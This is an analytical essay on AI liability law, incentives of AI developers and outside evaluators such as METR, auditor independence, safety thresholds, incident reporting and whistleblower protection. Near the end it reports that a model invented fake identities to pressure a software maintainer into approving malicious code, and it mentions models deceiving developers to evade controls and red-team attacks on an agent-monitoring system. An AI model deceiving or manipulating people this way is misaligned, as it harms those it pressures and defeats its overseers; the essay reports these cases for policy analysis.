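Suppose an AI developer deposits $1 billion with the government and forfeits it if inspectors find that it has broken its safety plan. If cutting corners would raise the chance of forfeiture from 2% to 10%, it would cost the developer an extra $80 million on average. The developer could lose the deposit well before any disaster, and it couldn't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt because the government already holds the money. However, a mine inspector can see whether a company has replaced the soil on a hillside, while an AI inspector may not be able to tell whether a system is safe, even after checking that the developer ran the promised tests.

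### Liability compared with safety rules

Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability is better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation is better when the harm could exceed a company's assets.
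- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation is better when victims may never sue, for example because they cannot tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper, because courts become involved only when something goes wrong, while regulators must monitor everyone.

If a disaster left no survivors, no company could pay and no victim could sue, so both of those considerations favour regulation as strongly as they can. The cost of running a regulator is trivial compared with the harm from such a disaster. Knowledge is the only consideration that still favours liability, and it is the one Weil relies on.

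Weil argues that regulators can force companies to adopt precautions that experts already understand, but cannot make them look for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for every risk has a reason to fund that search, or to delay a release until better methods exist. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had argued that liability should mostly fill the gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil would instead rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill its gaps.

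His argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks when the risk is extinction. Companies use what they know to reduce the costs they expect to bear. If near misses are rare, or awards exceed what a developer can pay, liability gives the developer little reason to use its knowledge against the largest risks. A regulator with a crude rule could still do better. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion accident, liability led the firm with $1 billion in assets to spend nothing on care. Requiring it to spend $50 million would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, even if officials did not know the best level of care.

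Shavell concluded that a combination of liability and regulation is often best. Weil favors one in which a regulator would estimate the worst harm a new system could do and require the developer to carry that much insurance. The developer could release the system only if an insurer would sell it the cover at a price it could afford. The regulator would not have to know how to make the system safe. However, no insurer would sell enough cover for the very worst harms.

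### The law in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mostly depend on state tort law. They must usually prove negligence or that an AI product was defective. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure whether AI models count as products. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but it is right about the uncertainty. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed against Character Technologies, but the ruling did not settle the question for other courts. Even if a court treats a model as a product, a victim who blames its design must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

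Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they keep their other defences, according to the website Humanoid Liability. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* reports that Michigan's legislature has considered punitive damages for chatbot harm to children.

An Illinois bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over the largest disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill covers events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. This is close to the opposite of Weil's proposal, since it would reduce liability for the disasters that developers are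 least able to pay for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would impose strict liability for such disasters. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but this would not by itself make a bankrupt developer able to pay them.

Several federal proposals address parts of the problem. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers under federal law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer is insolvent, a business that used its system may be liable in its place, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. That would give customers a reason to avoid developers with few assets.

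In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats were preparing further bills on liability and independent testing for January, when they take control of Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

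A Senate draft reported in September combines liability with regulation. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Weil warns that courts sometimes read federal safety rules as replacing state tort law, and wants any such statute to say explicitly that victims can still sue.

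The European Union has gone further on ordinary product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also removes member countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defects.

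In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that some scholars have gone further and proposed compulsory insurance and guarantee funds for autonomous systems. The revised directive requires neither. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who was only put at risk has no claim under it.

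## How AI companies and their safety evaluators are rewarded

Lawsuits and taxes put pressure on an AI company from outside, but the company's own staff make the first decisions about whether a system is safe enough to build or release. They sometimes take advice from outside evaluators, who test the system and give a verdict. What an evaluator gains or loses depends on that verdict and on what happens afterwards.

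| Verdict | No disaster | Disaster that people survive | Disaster that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The evaluator looks competent and the company profits from the release | Victims, courts and journalists blame them both | Nobody is left to blame them |
| Dangerous | The evaluator looks alarmist | People believe the evaluator next time | Nobody is left to give credit |

The last column is the same for both verdicts, so it gives an evaluator who cares only about her career no reason to prefer either. If extinction is the only disaster a system could cause, a verdict of "safe" will look right to anyone who can ever check it.

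A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a mistake. Suppose an evaluator finds a 5% chance that a system will cause a disaster, and the company spends three months reducing it to 0.5%. The warning has cut the expected harm by 90%, but there is a 99.5% chance that no disaster will happen and that critics will call the delay a waste. Programmers faced similar criticism after 1 January 2000. Governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated.

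### How little a quiet year proves

If the risk of disaster is 5% a year, the chance of a year without one is 95%. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 99.9%. Someone who initially thinks these two risk levels are equally likely should lower her probability for the higher one from 50% to 48.7% after one year without a disaster. It would take 44 such years to bring it below 10%.

Evaluators also sometimes treat a lack of reported trouble as evidence of safety. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from using AI to automate its own research (METR, 2026). METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR agreed with the conclusion, in part because nobody had reported serious trouble since the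 model's release.

A few months without signs of danger are stronger evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably have shown such signs by then. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before its release. If a dangerous model had an 80% chance of showing signs of danger within a few months of public use, seeing none in that time would lower the 50% to about 17%. If it had only a 5% chance of showing them, the 50% would fall only to about 49%.

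### What companies and their staff stand to gain

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares. If Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range Polymarket traders favoured, an employee with 0.001% of the company would hold shares worth $15 million.

Suppose an early release would raise the share price by 10% but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. The employee would gain about $1.5 million. If she values her life at $10 million, the extra risk costs her only $10,000. On selfish grounds, she should refuse only if she values her life at more than $1.5 billion. At $10 million a life, the same risk costs the world's 8 billion people $80 trillion.

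Her shares do give her a reason to prevent smaller disasters. An accident that halved the company's value would cost her $7.5 million. Listing the company on a stock market weakens that reason, because staff can usually sell their shares after a waiting period of a few months. Someone who sells early keeps the profit from a risk that has not yet done any harm, like the fund manager who collects performance fees until the crash.

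Listing also exposes a company to lawsuits if it misleads investors. These lawsuits make it expensive to hide a danger that could hurt the share price, but they protect people who buy the shares, and most of the people at risk will not own shares.

Competition pushes companies to neglect safety, as it does the teams in the race model. Trout describes a race for market share in which firms may feel that their survival is at stake, so they put too little of their research money into safety. Safety research also tends to have high upfront costs and to help rivals who did not pay for it, so developers, like separate insurers, may each wait for another to fund it.

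Trout adds that an accident like Three Mile Island could damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. This gives careful companies a reason to worry about careless ones, but the careless company bears only part of the damage. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to underestimate the risk.

On the other side, the leaders of these companies have reputations to lose as well as their own lives, and a disaster that people survived could ruin those reputations. Several have publicly called for slower development, which would cost their companies money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they could gain personally from a reckless release, but it doesn't remove the financial motive, because someone who wants to fund good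 causes also has a use for more money.

Companies can earn a reputation for safety before any outcome is known. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A poor grade carries no direct penalty, unlike a poor score on the index that Reti and Weil would use to set payments on catastrophe bonds. The grades also depend partly on how much a company discloses, and transparency was one reason for Anthropic's lead.

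### Who pays evaluators and who lets them in

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need AI companies' money. Donors who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming findings, so METR could still face financial pressure from them.

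AI companies let METR use their models for free, for both its research and its evaluations. More importantly, they decide whether METR can see unreleased systems and internal data. An evaluator that loses this access has much less to report, so access can influence an evaluator as a fee would.

The terms of METR's evaluations vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In another exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's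 *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should see the information and report their conclusions. It said evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially.

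### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest test of this approach so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, new systems could arrive too quickly for people to check each one before the next.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

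The main public evidence is a score that combines many tests of AI ability. It had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A reader with only the public figures therefore cannot tell whether the growth rate rose slightly or nearly tripled. METR had also seen internal measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and forecasts, which helped it narrow the range.

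Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not publish that evidence, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report or the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

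The company's reason deserves some weight. Publishing a better training method could help every rival move faster, which would make the race more dangerous and end Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic would make the same redactions for safety as for commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows why the hidden evidence matters. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up.

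Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gives the company's own snapshot of it. The snapshot is useful, but an outside check would show whether to trust it.

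### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published two months before the assessment, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it was not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared them.

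METR's conduct partly addresses this concern. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It has also published criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

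None of that gives METR the power to demand access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that is always honest can therefore still face pressure to soften its criticism, and a company that dislikes blunt evaluators can look for others.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the best protection is to publish the evidence behind a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that readers could then recognise a careless or overly friendly evaluator. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from rapid progress than a company's employees do, could also join the argument. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although METR told readers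 where the gaps were.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how to pay auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to a random sample of these plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

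Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

In response, the plants cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much the readings varied between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements.

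Some of this could carry over to AI. A government or an industry fund could pay evaluators and assign them to companies, and a law could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after a bad report. That would address the weakness SE Gyges describes. Random assignment would be harder because there are few leading developers and few people qualified to evaluate them.

The main difficulty is repeating the measurements. A technician can return to a chimney a week later and check whether the first reading was true. A second team could rerun a test of what a model can do, or check whether a company had fixed faults, such as the weaknesses that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. But nobody can measure whether a model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second evaluator could only give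 another opinion, and paying the two evaluators for agreeing would have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, since both could make the same mistake.

A law could still require evaluators to support each overall verdict with specific findings that others can test. A bonus for accuracy would have to depend on those findings.

### Thresholds that do not wait for harm

A safety rule that applies only after a catastrophe is no use against extinction. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up the company's progress, which is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing for its listing, Anthropic (November 2026) said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models.

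This kind of threshold can take effect while everyone is still alive. Its weakness is that the company makes the forecast, and a company that would rather not trigger its own rules has a reason to forecast slow progress, just as a forecaster who collects only if she survives has a reason to report a low risk. Anthropic made its announcement nearly four months after the date by which METR thought the company's models might have crossed the early warning threshold, and five days after METR published that view. The outside review may have hastened the decision, or the company may have reached it independently.

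A fixed number would leave less room for judgement. For example, the rule could apply once test scores rose 1.5 times as fast as before. But METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so the company and its evaluators would also have to agree on the method in advance.

### A delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

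A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a race, and if the delay prevents a disaster, nobody will ever be able to show that it did. Anthropic's decision to delay therefore counts against the idea that companies respond only to rewards they can collect. However, Anthropic itself chose how long to delay, and it immediately received public credit for the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delayed training. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, so the later training run could start with better methods. The estimate covers only timing. If six weeks of work made the company's models much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more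 than a two- or three-day postponement alone.

### Reporting incidents

Evaluators can learn much more from whether serious incidents occur than from the absence of disaster. Suppose serious incidents are ten times as common as disasters. A company with a 5% yearly risk of disaster would have a 50% chance of an incident each year, and one with a 0.1% risk would have a 1% chance. An observer who considers the two risks equally likely should lower her probability for the higher one from 50% to 34% after a single year without an incident. Without incident data, she would need almost fourteen years without a disaster to reach 34%.

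This works only if companies look for incidents and report them. A company that searches hard will find more incidents, so it may appear more dangerous than a rival that does not look. American aviation regulators address a similar problem by waiving the usual penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include some incidents in which nobody has been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

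Companies report some incidents voluntarily. For example, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Amodei's September commitment would let embedded evaluators report incidents too, so the decision would not rest only with people whose shares might lose value.

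### Employees who disagree

Employees often see a problem before any evaluator does, but a company can make it expensive for them to speak up. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

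California's law now bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections cover only staff whose job includes managing such risks, so an engineer in another department may have to rely on other laws.

An employee who is protected from dismissal can still lose money on her shares. If the woman with $15 million in shares gave a warning that lowered the share price by 10%, she would lose $1.5 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the large penalties that their information leads to. Even 30% of California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, a fifth of her loss.
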